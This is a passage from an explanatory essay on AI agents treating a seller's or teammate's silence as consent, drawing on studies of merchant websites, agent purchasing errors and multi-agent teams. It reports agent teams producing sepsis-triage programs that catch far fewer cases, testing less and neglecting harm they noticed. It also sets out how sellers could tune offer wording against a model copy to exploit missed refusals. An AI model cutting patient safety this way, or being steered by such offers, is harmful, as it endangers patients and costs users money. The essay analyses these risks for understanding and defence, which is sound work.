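Sellers can be silent too, and the agent then has to decide what a missing term means. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) studied whether merchants' websites tell an agent enough to carry out a user's instructions. In the opening example, an agent has to book three nights at a resort within a fixed budget. The page gives a nightly rate and mentions a mandatory charge that the rate includes, but it doesn't mention tax, so even after reading the whole page the agent can't tell whether the stay fits the budget.

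None of the four large merchants examined in detail published terms that let an agent confirm an offer met the user's requirements. Each left either the total price or a refund term open. The resort did state its exact cancellation rule, which was too strict for the user, so an agent could decline the offer without knowing the total price.

They then used a program to check 330 merchants with online shops. It found that the full total could be worked out at only 18 and was left open at 178, usually because of tax (137) and otherwise because of shipping (41). At the rest, the program couldn't read the pages or couldn't decide. The figure of 18 is probably too low. An AI model that reviewed a sample of the program's verdicts on prices and other terms agreed with only 62% of them, and most of the errors had made merchants look less clear than they were.

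An agent that reads a missing tax line as "no tax" makes the same mistake as a supplier that reads a missing reply as "yes". Agents in the merchant study couldn't buy anything, so the study doesn't show how often they make this assumption. Li and colleagues tested a similar one in a shop where the search results showed the price of a basic version, and the price of the version the user needed appeared only on the product page. GPT-5.6 Terra, a smaller model than Sol, wrongly bought the product priced this way in 35 of 60 attempts.

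The agent's notes are also usually the only record of what the page said before the purchase. If the hotel later adds $90 in tax, the user has little evidence that the page left it out. An agent with a strict budget should ask for the total or decline to book, because the seller can supply a missing figure much more easily than the user can dispute the charge afterwards.

### Teams in which nobody objects

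Firms also use teams of agents, and a coordinating agent could easily adopt the rule that its plan goes ahead unless a member objects. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason to distrust such a rule. The study compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The program couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

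Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, wrote programs whose catch rate was 59 percentage points lower than that of a single agent's programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A model's behaviour on one task therefore does not reliably predict how a team of its copies will behave on another.

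Transcripts of the sepsis task suggest that teams did worse than single agents because they tested the finished program less often, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix harm they had noticed. Across the models, these three behaviours accounted for about 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but much less of it in the news task. Agents in teams tended to stick to their own part of the work. Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and give every agent a written safety specification.

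Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test a rule that counts quiet members as agreeing, so applying their results to one is an inference. It seems fairly safe, because an agent that never checks a plan stays silent, as does an agent that checks it and approves.

Suppose one plan in five has a serious flaw, any agent that checks will find the flaw and object, and nobody objects to a sound plan. If each of eight agents has an independent 50% chance of checking, a flawed plan gets past all of them only 0.4% of the time, and an unchallenged plan is almost certainly sound. If each agent assumes that another will check, and so has only a 5% chance of checking, a flawed plan gets through 66% of the time. About 14% of unchallenged plans are then flawed, compared with 20% of all plans, so the agents' silence gives the coordinator very little evidence that a plan is sound.

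The calculation also assumes that the agents' checks are independent. Eight copies of one model may all miss the same flaw, so eight checks may catch little more than a single check would.

### Ten thousand users and a $5 charge

Suppose a seller offers the agents of 10,000 users a $5-a-month service that starts unless the agent refuses, and the agents fail to refuse 3% of the time. The seller gains 300 customers who didn't want the service, and earns $1,500 in the first month and $18,000 in a year if none of them cancels. If each message costs a tenth of a cent, sending them all costs $10, which two customers' first payments would cover. Each customer loses at most $60 in the year, so few would think it worth complaining.

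The seller can also repeat this with a different $5 service every month. If the misses are independent, after a year it has 3,600 unwanted subscriptions and has collected $117,000, and about 31% of the users are paying for at least one. Consumer law prohibits many sales of this kind, but it protects firms much less.

This risk is an inference, because none of the experiments involved sellers flooding agents with offers. It fits Katz's argument that sellers will make too many offers if silence counts as acceptance, and researchers have observed agents making the mistakes it depends on. A 3% rate of missed refusals may be optimistic. In *SusBench*, agents left preselected extras in place at least 63% of the time. At that rate, the seller would charge 6,300 customers a total of $31,500 a month. An agent with a clear instruction to refuse all new charges should do much better.

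Missed refusals may not be independent either, because thousands of users can rely on the same model. An average of 3% could mean that 300 different users miss a refusal each month, or that the model handles 97 offers out of 100 correctly for everyone and gets the other three wrong for everyone. Each of those three would bring the seller 10,000 customers and $50,000 a month. A seller could look for such an offer by testing different wordings on its own copy of the model and sending only the one that worked.

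A model can behave very uniformly in laboratory tests. In the grocery shop, Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the preselected product in all 600 of the choices it made without reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the product with the customer-satisfaction label every time. These experiments don't measure whether real users have lost money through identical errors. Uniformity also has an advantage, because a developer who finds the error can correct it for everyone at once, whereas 10,000 careless people would each have to learn to read the small print.

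An outage could have the same effect even if the model makes no misjudgment. Suppose all 10,000 agents depend on one provider, whose service goes down for six hours. If the offer arrives just after the failure and expires within four hours, no agent can refuse it, and the seller records 10,000 acceptances. This is also an inference, but it assumes only an ordinary breakdown and a short deadline. If the offer had required a yes, the seller would have lost some sales during the outage, and the users would have owed nothing.
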